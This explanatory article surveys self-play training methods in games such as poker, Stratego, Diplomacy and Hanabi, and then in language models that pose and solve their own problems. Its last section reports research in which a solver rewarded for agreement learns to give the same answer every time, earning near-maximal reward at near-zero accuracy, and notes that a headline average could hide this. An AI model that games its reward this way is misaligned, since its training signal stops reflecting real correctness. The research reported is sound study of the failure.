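In a finite game with exact best responses, double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium. At each step, the mixture is an equilibrium among the agents already in the population, so only a new agent can beat it. Each new agent that does is added to the population, which can't grow forever because the game has finitely many pure strategies. Once no new agent can beat the mixture, its exploitability is zero.

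That may happen only after the population contains every pure strategy. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has more strategies. The strategies form a circle, and each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. If the number of strategies is odd, the only unexploitable mixture uses all of them equally. Exploitability can stay at 1 until the last strategy is added to the population.

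StarCraft II has far too many pure strategies for this, so developers have to stop early. The guarantee then offers little help, because exploitability can rise from one round to the next. McAleer and colleagues give an example with three strategies, here called X, Y and Z. Y beats X by 1, Z beats Y by 2, and X and Z tie. A population containing only X has an exploitability of 1, and the best response is Y. With X and Y in the population, the equilibrium is always to play Y, which loses to Z by 2. A developer who stopped after this round would have a more exploitable strategy than at the start.

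The problem is that PSRO optimizes the mixture only against opponents already in the population. McAleer and colleagues' alternative, anytime double oracle, chooses the mixture that does best against its strongest opponent in the full game. In the example, it plays X two thirds of the time and Y one third, and neither Y nor Z can win more than 2/3 on average. Exploitability never increases under this rule, because a larger population still allows every mixture that the smaller one did.

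Finding that mixture in a large game requires an opponent from outside the population, so the practical version trains one continuously. As this opponent learns to beat the mixture, a no-regret rule such as multiplicative weights adjusts the mixture. The guarantee becomes approximate and depends on the opponent staying close to a true best response. In a small version of Battleship, exploitability varied more than under ordinary PSRO, possibly because the rounds were too short for the mixture to settle.

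### Adding mixed strategies

Anytime double oracle still adds only pure strategies, so it remains slow on the long version of rock-paper-scissors. Self-play PSRO, also by McAleer and colleagues, also adds a mixed strategy in each round. It trains a second new agent against the opponent that is learning to beat the mixture. The second agent keeps changing as that opponent learns, and the second agent's average strategy over the round is added to the population.

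To get this average, the researchers save a sample of the agent's moves throughout the round and train one network to imitate them, so they don't need to store many checkpoints.

Self-play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than the other two methods in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, small Battleship and a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. In the repeated game, the final mixture after five rounds gave much more weight to the averaged agents than to the ordinary best responses. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also tested adding the agent's last version instead of its average, which still beat ordinary PSRO, but by less. This result fits the theory of small games, where the average strategy improves while the latest one may keep cycling.

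The advantage is largest early in a run. Later, self-play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than the anytime method, and its exploitability can rise slightly. The researchers suggest switching methods partway through but have no principled rule for when. The games are also tiny compared with StarCraft II. The version of Leduc poker they used has 9,457 states.

### Training agents on their strengths

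Balduzzi and colleagues identified a different limitation of PSRO in the disc game. Once the population contains a rock-paper-scissors trio spaced evenly around the centre, PSRO has an unexploitable mixture and stops. Agents further from the centre would beat a weak opponent by more, but PSRO never adds them to the population.

Their alternative, the rectified Nash response, trains a new version of every agent with a positive probability in the equilibrium. Each new version trains only against agents that the original already beats or ties with, and faces them in proportion to their equilibrium probabilities. The rock-like agent trains against the scissors-like one and learns to beat it by a larger margin, which moves the rock-like agent outward. Training against the paper-like agent would make the rock-like agent more like scissors, and the population would shrink towards the centre.

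AlphaStar's main agents instead concentrate on the opponents that beat them. The difference makes sense because DeepMind wanted a single strong agent for each race and relied on exploiters for variety, while Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covered as many useful strategies as possible.

The rectified response was one of the three population methods in their Colonel Blotto experiment and in the second allocation game, where players place servers on a map to attract customers. The other two were ordinary PSRO and training against all past agents equally. With the same number of training updates, the rectified response produced a population that outperformed those of the other two methods and self-play, and this advantage held over a wide range of amounts of training. Ordinary PSRO did about as well as training against all past agents equally, so calculating an equilibrium brought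 little benefit on its own in these games.

Ignoring weaknesses can also be risky. If every agent has a peculiar flaw that only one specialist can exploit, the rectified method may fill the population with specialists that are useless against any other agent.

### The costs of a population

Population methods also have settings that can make them fail. Hernandez and colleagues tested PSRO on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which agents remember the last three rounds. A new agent joined the population once it reached a chosen win rate over a chosen number of games. Small changes in this rule had large effects on runs of about 12,000 games:

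| Win rate required over 30 games | Final population | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 332 | More than 2 days |
| 75% | 139 | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 80% | 118 | 55 minutes |
| 85% | 1 | 4 minutes |

The first agent played almost at random, which is close to the equilibrium of this game, so no new agent could beat it reliably. None ever joined the population when the required win rate was 85%. With the threshold at 60%, an agent that wins half its games on average will pass a 30-game test about 18% of the time, so luck probably admitted many agents that were no better than the existing ones. Solving for the equilibrium then took 95% of the training time.

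Agents trained using PSRO, with 50 games and a 72% threshold, improved at first, but those after the 37th checkpoint lost to some of those between the 20th and 26th. Training against all earlier versions equally often did better, with most checkpoints beating most of their predecessors. Agents trained against only the more recent half of earlier versions lost to versions just older than that. These comparisons come from single runs, although Hernandez and colleagues say the behaviour was typical.

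They also compared the populations as wholes and found them about equally good. Self-play did slightly better than PSRO and full-history training, although its individual agents kept cycling. It had quickly found separate agents that favoured rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those three is enough for balanced play. In a game this simple, keeping the agents from an ordinary self-play run can therefore be an alternative that needs less computation.

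Filling in the table of results takes much more computation as the population grows, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With 900 agents there are about 400,000 pairs, and 100 games for each would take about 40 million games. Vinyals and colleagues used about 130 million games to analyse their league. Balduzzi and colleagues left out the computation needed for the table when they compared methods, as did McAleer, Wang and colleagues, which makes PSRO appear to need less computation than it does.

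Exploiters also add to the computation needed for training. AlphaStar's twelve agents each used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, or almost 17,000 chip-days in total. Nine of the twelve were exploiters, so three quarters of that computation went into agents that DeepMind never entered in the ranked matches.

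## Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy: hidden information and more than two players

Chess and Go have a pure strategy that is safe against every opponent. Poker has none because some information is hidden. Zhang and colleagues define a game of perfect information as one in which players move one at a time and everyone knows the full state and history of play. Poker doesn't meet this definition because the cards are private, and neither does rock-paper-scissors, because both players choose at once.

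### Why a poker player has to bluff at random

A three-card poker game is enough to show the problem. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The first player gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the second player always holds the king. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

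With the ace, betting never costs the first player anything. That leaves two choices: how often the first player bluffs by betting with the queen (b), and how often the second player calls (c). The ace earns 1 + c chips on average. The queen earns 1 − 3c if it bluffs and −1 if it checks. The first player's average profit over the two cards is therefore

(c + 2b − 3bc)/2.

If the first player always bluffs, the second should always call. The first should then never bluff, so the second should always fold, and the first should go back to always bluffing. A bet looks the same with either card, so any fixed reply is wrong for one of them, and the first player can exploit it. If the second player could see the card, they would fold to the ace and call the queen, and neither player would need to randomise.

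In the only equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a third of their queens, the second calls two thirds of the time, and the first player wins an average of a third of a chip per game. If x is the amount by which b exceeds 1/3, and y the amount by which c exceeds 2/3, the first player's average profit is 1/3 − 1.5xy. Apart from the constants, this is the game with payoff xy, so simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

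Hidden information doesn't always require randomising. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) found a fixed strategy that always wins for the first player on a 3 × 3 board. They suspect that no such strategy exists on a 4 × 4 board.

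### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The no-regret rules that work for rock-paper-scissors keep a score for each pure strategy. This is impractical in poker, where a pure strategy fixes an action for every situation. A player with only 20 two-way decisions has more than a million pure strategies.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps scores for individual decisions instead. An information state is everything a player knows when they have to act, such as "I hold the queen" or "my opponent has bet". CFR repeats four steps:

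1. At each information state, calculate what each action would have earned if both players otherwise followed their current strategies.
2. Subtract what the player's current mixture of actions earned there. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
3. Weight the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this information state, and add it to the action's running total. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, which is why the regret is "counterfactual".
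4. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring actions whose total is negative. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

In the three-card game, suppose both players start by choosing every action half the time. Bluffing with the queen loses 0.5 chips on average and checking it loses 1, so the mixture loses 0.75. Bluffing has a regret of 0.25 and checking has a regret of −0.25. The queen comes up half the time, so CFR halves these regrets to 0.125 and −0.125, and the first player bluffs with every queen in the next round. For the second player, calling breaks even, because a bet is equally likely to come from either card, while folding loses a chip. The second player therefore always calls in the next round.

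| Round | First player bluffs | Second player calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 100% | 0% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |

By round 14 the players have cycled back to their round 2 strategies. Averaged over the first 13 rounds, the first player bluffs 41% of the time and the second calls 54% of the time. These average strategies are already better than the ones in round 14, with an exploitability of 0.09 compared with 0.25.

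The averages keep improving because a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at their information states. If every local regret per round goes to zero, so does the exploitability of the average strategy, by the same no-regret argument as in rock-paper-scissors. (In longer games, the average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach the decision.)

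CFR led to the first solution of a form of poker that people play competitively. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin computed a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The best possible counter-strategy wins, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per game against it, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Someone who played that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident from the results that they had an edge.

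The computation took about 900 years of processor-core time. It used CFR+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero. In the three-card game, the total for bluffing under ordinary CFR falls to −1.75 by round 6 and takes three more rounds to become positive again. CFR+ brings bluffing back as soon as it becomes profitable. Bowling and colleagues found that the latest strategy itself came very close to equilibrium under CFR+, so they used it instead of storing the average. They observed this but did not prove that it always happens.

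### A penalty for moving away from a reference

CFR is harder to use when a game is too large to go through completely, because the program has to estimate regrets from a sample of games. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the simplest correction for sampling produces very noisy estimates, especially in long games, and that neural networks learn poorly from noisy estimates. It is also awkward to extract CFR's result, an average strategy, from a series of networks.

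Regularisation changes the game so that the latest strategy settles down. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. In the game with payoff xy, let the reference be (x₀, y₀), and let the penalties be (α/2)(x − x₀)² and (α/2)(y − y₀)², where α sets their strength. The gradient steps become

new x = x + h(y − α(x − x₀))
new y = y − h(x + α(y − y₀)).

There is now one point where neither player has an incentive to move. Each step multiplies the squared distance from that point by (1 − hα)² + h². Without a penalty (α = 0), this factor is 1 + h², so the players spiral outward. With h = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the factor is about 0.91, and after 50 steps the players' distance from the point has fallen by 90%.

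That point is generally not the equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty holds the players near the reference. With the reference at (1, 0) they settle at (0.2, −0.4), while the equilibrium is (0, 0). The remedy is to make the resting point the new reference and start again:

| Reference | Where the players settle | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.45 |
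| (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.20 |
| (−0.12, −0.16) | (−0.088, 0.016) | 0.09 |

Each move of the reference multiplies the distance by α/√(1 + α²). A weak penalty therefore leaves the players closer to the true equilibrium, but they need more and smaller steps to settle. With a strong penalty they settle quickly, but the reference has to move more times.

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, applies the idea to probabilities. Given the current strategy π_t and a reference ρ (the "magnet"), the next strategy is the π that maximises

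expected payoff − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The second term pulls the strategy towards the magnet, and the third limits how far one update can go, with η as the step size. Setting α to zero turns the update into multiplicative weights, the rule that drifts away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. If α is positive and the magnet gives all actions equal probability, each update shrinks the lead that one action has built up over another.

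### Stratego

DeepMind used regularisation to train DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego. In this board game, each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the enemy pieces stand but learn a piece's rank only when it fights. DeepNash trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. Once play had settled, the new strategy became the reference, as in the xy example. The program uses no search. DeepMind (2022) reports that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

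A stronger program, Ataraxos, later beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, it won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that Ataraxos is the first AI system to beat top-ranked human players by a large margin.

Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself, about 1/34 as many as DeepNash, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Training took a week on 16 graphics chips. A second network, trained for four days on four chips, estimates which pieces the opponent is hiding. Ataraxos uses these estimates to set up plausible versions of the position and simulate the results of its possible moves.

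Its developers also shrank the strategy updates as training went on, to prevent cycling. In small games, smaller updates slow the outward drift of simple learning rules but don't reverse it, so this probably isn't the only reason training was stable.

These results show that both programs are strong, but they do not measure exploitability. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew it was fixed, so he could look for weaknesses and return to them. That makes the match a better test of exploitability than games against opponents who play the program once. But 20 games over three weeks is a very short search compared with the thousands of GPU-days used to train the attackers that beat KataGo.

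### Exact exploitability in five large games

Researchers have usually measured exploitability in games as small as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. In larger games they relied on matches between programs, which can give misleading results when strategies beat each other in a cycle. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in games with millions of information states, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. This let them test whether hidden information requires specialised training methods.

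Four of their five games are versions of 3 × 3 Hex and noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to play on an occupied square chooses another in the classical version and loses the turn in the "abrupt" version. The fifth is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the combined result of their own and their opponent's hidden dice.

They compared seven algorithms:

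- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play
- PSRO, the population method based on double oracle
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash
- PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, three policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that did better than expected

PPO and PPG were not designed specifically for games, but like magnetic mirror descent, they limit the size of each update. They usually also include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. This bonus works much like a magnet that chooses all actions equally often.

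For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then trained the five best combinations again with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first run would not make an algorithm look better than it was. This added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted ten million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

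The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were about equal to one another. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. The table shows PPO's average result per game against three of the others, where 1 means winning every game and 0 means breaking even:

| Game | Information states | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
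|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 million | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

PSRO was especially exploitable. In the four board games, about half of its settings scored 0.99 or more, where 1 means that a best response wins every game. Even the best tenth scored about 0.72 to 0.80. Training each new agent for longer made PSRO more exploitable, presumably because fewer agents could then be trained within the ten million steps.

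The study undermines a common belief that general-purpose methods fail in games with hidden information. Earlier researchers had mostly included PPO as a weak baseline, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that those researchers set its entropy bonus too low. The best results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

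However, the entropy bonus is itself a form of regularisation, and changing it alone drastically affected exploitability. The results therefore don't show that self-play works without protection against cycling. They support the theory of regularised learning, but suggest that a simple version is enough.

The neural methods are still not close to perfect. In phantom noughts and crosses, a trained opponent won about 0.14 per game against magnetic mirror descent, so the method's exploitability was at least that high. CFR+, which stores a separate entry for every information state, reduced exploitability to 0.0016 after 512 passes through the game. Fictitious play, storing entries the same way, was still at 0.10.

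Rudolph and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their comparison. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, so the anytime and self-play variants of PSRO might do better. Preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after ten million steps, which is far less training than DeepNash had. The researchers had predicted the outcome, and one of them, Sokota, had invented magnetic mirror descent. But they gave every algorithm the same number of trials and published all the runs.

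Generals.io, a much larger game in which players expand across a map and see only the area near their own territory, provides some independent support. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics chips with ordinary policy-gradient self-play, rewarding only wins and losses. Straka and Schmid note in a shorter account that they dropped both imitation of human play and population-based training, which AlphaStar had relied on. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month test on the public server, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

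Straka and colleagues also found that the network played better with a moving average of its weights than with the latest weights. This average mostly covers recent, similar versions of the network, so it smooths out the latest changes. It differs from the average strategy in fictitious play, which would mix the play of very different past agents.

### Where the two-player guarantee stops

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, so an agent that finds one through self-play has this guarantee even against opponents it has never met. The guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum.

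Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one choice differs from the other two, that player pays one chip to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. Three copies of an agent could learn to always choose heads, which is an equilibrium because anyone who switched alone would lose two chips. Another training run could settle on tails instead. An agent from the heads run that plays with two agents from the tails run loses two chips every game.

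Every strategy in this game loses on average against some pair of opponents. Even an agent that chooses at random loses an average of one chip per game against two players who always choose tails, and no strategy can guarantee a better average. An agent's results depend on the other players' habits, but in self-play it encounters only its own.

The no-regret argument also fails with three players, because it relies on two players' average payoffs summing to zero. The players' average strategies therefore need not form an equilibrium.

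Diplomacy has this problem on a much larger scale. Seven players each control a European power, write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, and a player whom nobody supports makes little progress. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown trained an agent called DORA without any human data. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the guarantee applies. When they extended the method to all seven players, the resulting agent did well among copies of itself but poorly among agents trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play had found one incompatible with human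 play.

The basic rules and the general approach were the same in both versions, which suggests that the failure came from the number of players and not from Diplomacy's complexity. However, the seven-player game is also much larger.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, kept self-play but penalized the agent for moving away from a model of human play. The formula resembles magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the magnet. In a two-player zero-sum game, the magnet serves to stabilize training, and training can move it freely. In Diplomacy, it also determines which habits the agent learns, so it has to stay close to how people play. Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants and finished first and third in an Elo ranking.

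Having more than two players doesn't always cause such failures. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player poker using a form of CFR in self-play, although no theorem guaranteed that it would work. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals and won about 0.05 big blinds per hand. Poker players have few opportunities to help one another, and the rules forbid cooperation. A strategy learned through self-play therefore depends less on the other players' habits than it does in Diplomacy.

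### Private conventions in Hanabi

In a fully cooperative game, self-play can produce a nearly perfect team whose members are almost useless as partners for anyone else. Hanabi is a card game in which all players share one score of up to 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players can give only a limited number of hints about colours or numbers. Good teams use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. For example, two partners could agree that a hint about red means "play your newest card".

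Copies of an agent can develop such conventions without outside agreement, because sender and receiver share one network. A convention only has to work between the copies, so separate training runs can arrive at different ones. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster tested this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Agents trained with a leading self-play method scored about 24 points with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same method.

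A cross-play matrix of checkpoints from one run might not show this at all, because later checkpoints can inherit the conventions of earlier ones. To detect it, researchers have to pair agents from independent runs or pair agents with people.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the cause with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both score 1 point for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. But if two independent runs each settle on one of the nine at random, players from different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The lever worth 0.9 is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

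Other-play randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for each partner during training. In the lever game it shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent can't rely on "the third lever" and learns to choose the tenth. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, which prevents conventions that give a particular colour an arbitrary meaning. Agents trained this way scored much higher with partners from other runs, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people. The method removes only conventions that depend on symmetries the developers have identified, so agents from different runs can still learn incompatible conventions of other kinds.

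## Language models that train on problems and games they make for themselves

In Go, poker and Hanabi, people wrote the rules, and the rules decide the result. Mathematics, programming and general reasoning usually involve no opponent, so someone has to supply problems for language models to train on. Since 2025, several research groups have let the models supply their own. In some schemes, one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them. In others, two copies play a simple game, and the researchers test whether the practice improves the model's reasoning on other tasks.

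Most games lack an outside standard, but in these experiments researchers can test the model on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers that it did not train on.

### Posing problems and solving them

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to work out one of these three parts from the others: the output, an input that would produce the output, or a program that fits several examples.

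Running the code does two jobs. It screens out programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice, and it marks the solver's answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 7/8, and one it gets right half the time earns 1/2. Tasks that are almost impossible usually earn nothing, because the solver fails them on every attempt. If the solver's true chance of success is q and it makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when q is about 26%.

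Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of programming models, and averaged the results on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on code.

Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter coder model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people scored 48.6. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 when it started from the same version. Training on self-made problems therefore came close to training on human-selected ones, and the choice of starting model explains the coder model's lead.

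### Using agreement as the answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions whose answers a computer cannot check by running code. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, set out the rewards. The Solver answers each question several times, and s is now the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The Challenger earns

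min(s, 1 − s) − a penalty for repetition.

The first part is highest when half the attempts agree. The penalty grows with the share of the current batch that uses similar wording. The Solver then trains on the questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the most common answer is right. If half the attempts make the same mistake, the Challenger gets the highest reward and the Solver learns to repeat the mistake. Even so, the method works at first. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model not yet trained to follow instructions, gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues also report that a model twice that size gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

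### Games with fixed rules

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on games, so it needs no answer key. The model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a simple trading game. It writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward is the result of the game.

In these games, one seat has an advantage over the other, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each game and seat, and reward the model only for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

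With the correction, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to only 39.7%.

Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model gained 1.4. Much of the large gain may therefore come from abilities that ordinary further training would also have brought out. The game results fit this explanation. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the SPIRAL model's average win rate across six games was 59.5%, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

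Some habits of reasoning did seem to carry over from the games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning produced late in training. It detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It detected expected-value calculations, which are useful in poker, in 78% of the transcripts but only 28% of the solutions.

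Training on three small games soon offers little that is new. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more games. The models can fill in a game's rules, but they cannot change the code that assigns rewards or hides information. A second model then programs the same game from its written description, without seeing the first version. *GAMESMITH* rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results from the same moves. This process produced 26 new games, for a collection of 336 including the original three and their variations.

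Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 45.5% to 64.9% over 13 benchmarks. Most of the gain came from first learning to imitate a model eight times its size playing these games, which brought it to 62.5%. Its own self-play then added 2.4 points. On three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

The imitation stage provides better evidence that variety matters. With the same number of recorded games, the average rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23. Over the whole imitation stage, logical reasoning improved most, by 28.5 points, and knowledge improved least, by 6.7. For the model Mistral-Nemo, however, training on ordinary reasoning problems worked better than training on games, by 5.8 points.

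### Four causes of a flat curve

During SPIRAL's training, the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier was 52.3%, then 51.7%, then 50.9%, while its benchmark scores rose. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed opponent instead, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play.

Proposer and solver schemes also produce flat accuracy curves by design, because the proposer makes the tasks harder as the solver improves. In R-Diverse, a modified version of R-Zero, Li and colleagues tested the solver from each of the five rounds on 200 questions from every round, much like a cross-play matrix. Each time the proposer wrote new questions, the current solver answered between 47% and 51% of them correctly. But on the first round's questions, accuracy rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% at the end.

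A flat curve can therefore accompany steady progress. It can also have four less welcome causes:

| Cause | What is happening | How to detect it | Does running the code prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Training keeps returning to earlier kinds of task, and the solver loses old skills as it gains new ones | Test every solver on the tasks from every round | No |
| Collapse | The solver earns a high reward for wrong answers, or trains on tasks with no definite answer | Check answers to problems kept out of training | Yes, in the Python experiments below, if it screens the tasks |
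| Plateau | The tasks have nothing left to teach the solver | Measure how much new material each round adds | No |
| Gap in strength | The solver fails or succeeds on every attempt, so no attempt earns more than another | Count the tasks on which all attempts earn the same reward | No |

### Collapse: screening tasks or marking answers

Absolute Zero runs code both to screen the tasks and to grade the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests the screening, which it calls data gating, separately from the grading, which it calls reward grounding.

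Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to predict what Python programs would print. When the gate was on, it admitted a program to training only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward was either grounded, which meant its answer had to match the real output, or based on agreement, which meant each of its 16 attempts was scored by the share of attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward likewise depended on either the real output or the output the proposer predicted.

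Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which a valid program always has exactly one answer. The last two columns give the accuracy after training:

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
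| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language. In Python, regardless of the reward, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum but its accuracy was close to zero. Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible. The training method compares the attempts with one another, so once they all earn the same reward, nothing pushes the solver towards a different answer.

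The Python runs failed even when answers were marked against the real output. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from one run to the next, for instance because Python printed the items of a set in a different order. The solver could not learn to predict such outputs. Programs in the toy language always gave the same output, and there the solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy.

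Giving only the proposer access to the real output even made the collapse faster. The proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to agree with one another.

Pu and colleagues tested a leaky gate by letting through a set share of the programs that should have failed. When 5% got through, the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems hardly changed. When 20% got through, test accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was only 0.4%. Even then, an average that included other kinds of problem remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

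So in these experiments, giving each task a definite answer mattered more than basing the solver's reward on that answer. The evidence comes from one small model and tasks that a computer can screen by running them. R-Zero's written questions have no equally simple test, and a language model judging them could make mistakes.

### Questions that keep coming back

R-Zero lost most of its early gains in the R-Diverse experiments. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to where it started.

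Li and colleagues trace this to repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds without penalty. It also compares wording, so it can miss that a puzzle about chickens and rabbits needs the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and found that the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% as training went on, even though the falling penalty suggested growing variety.

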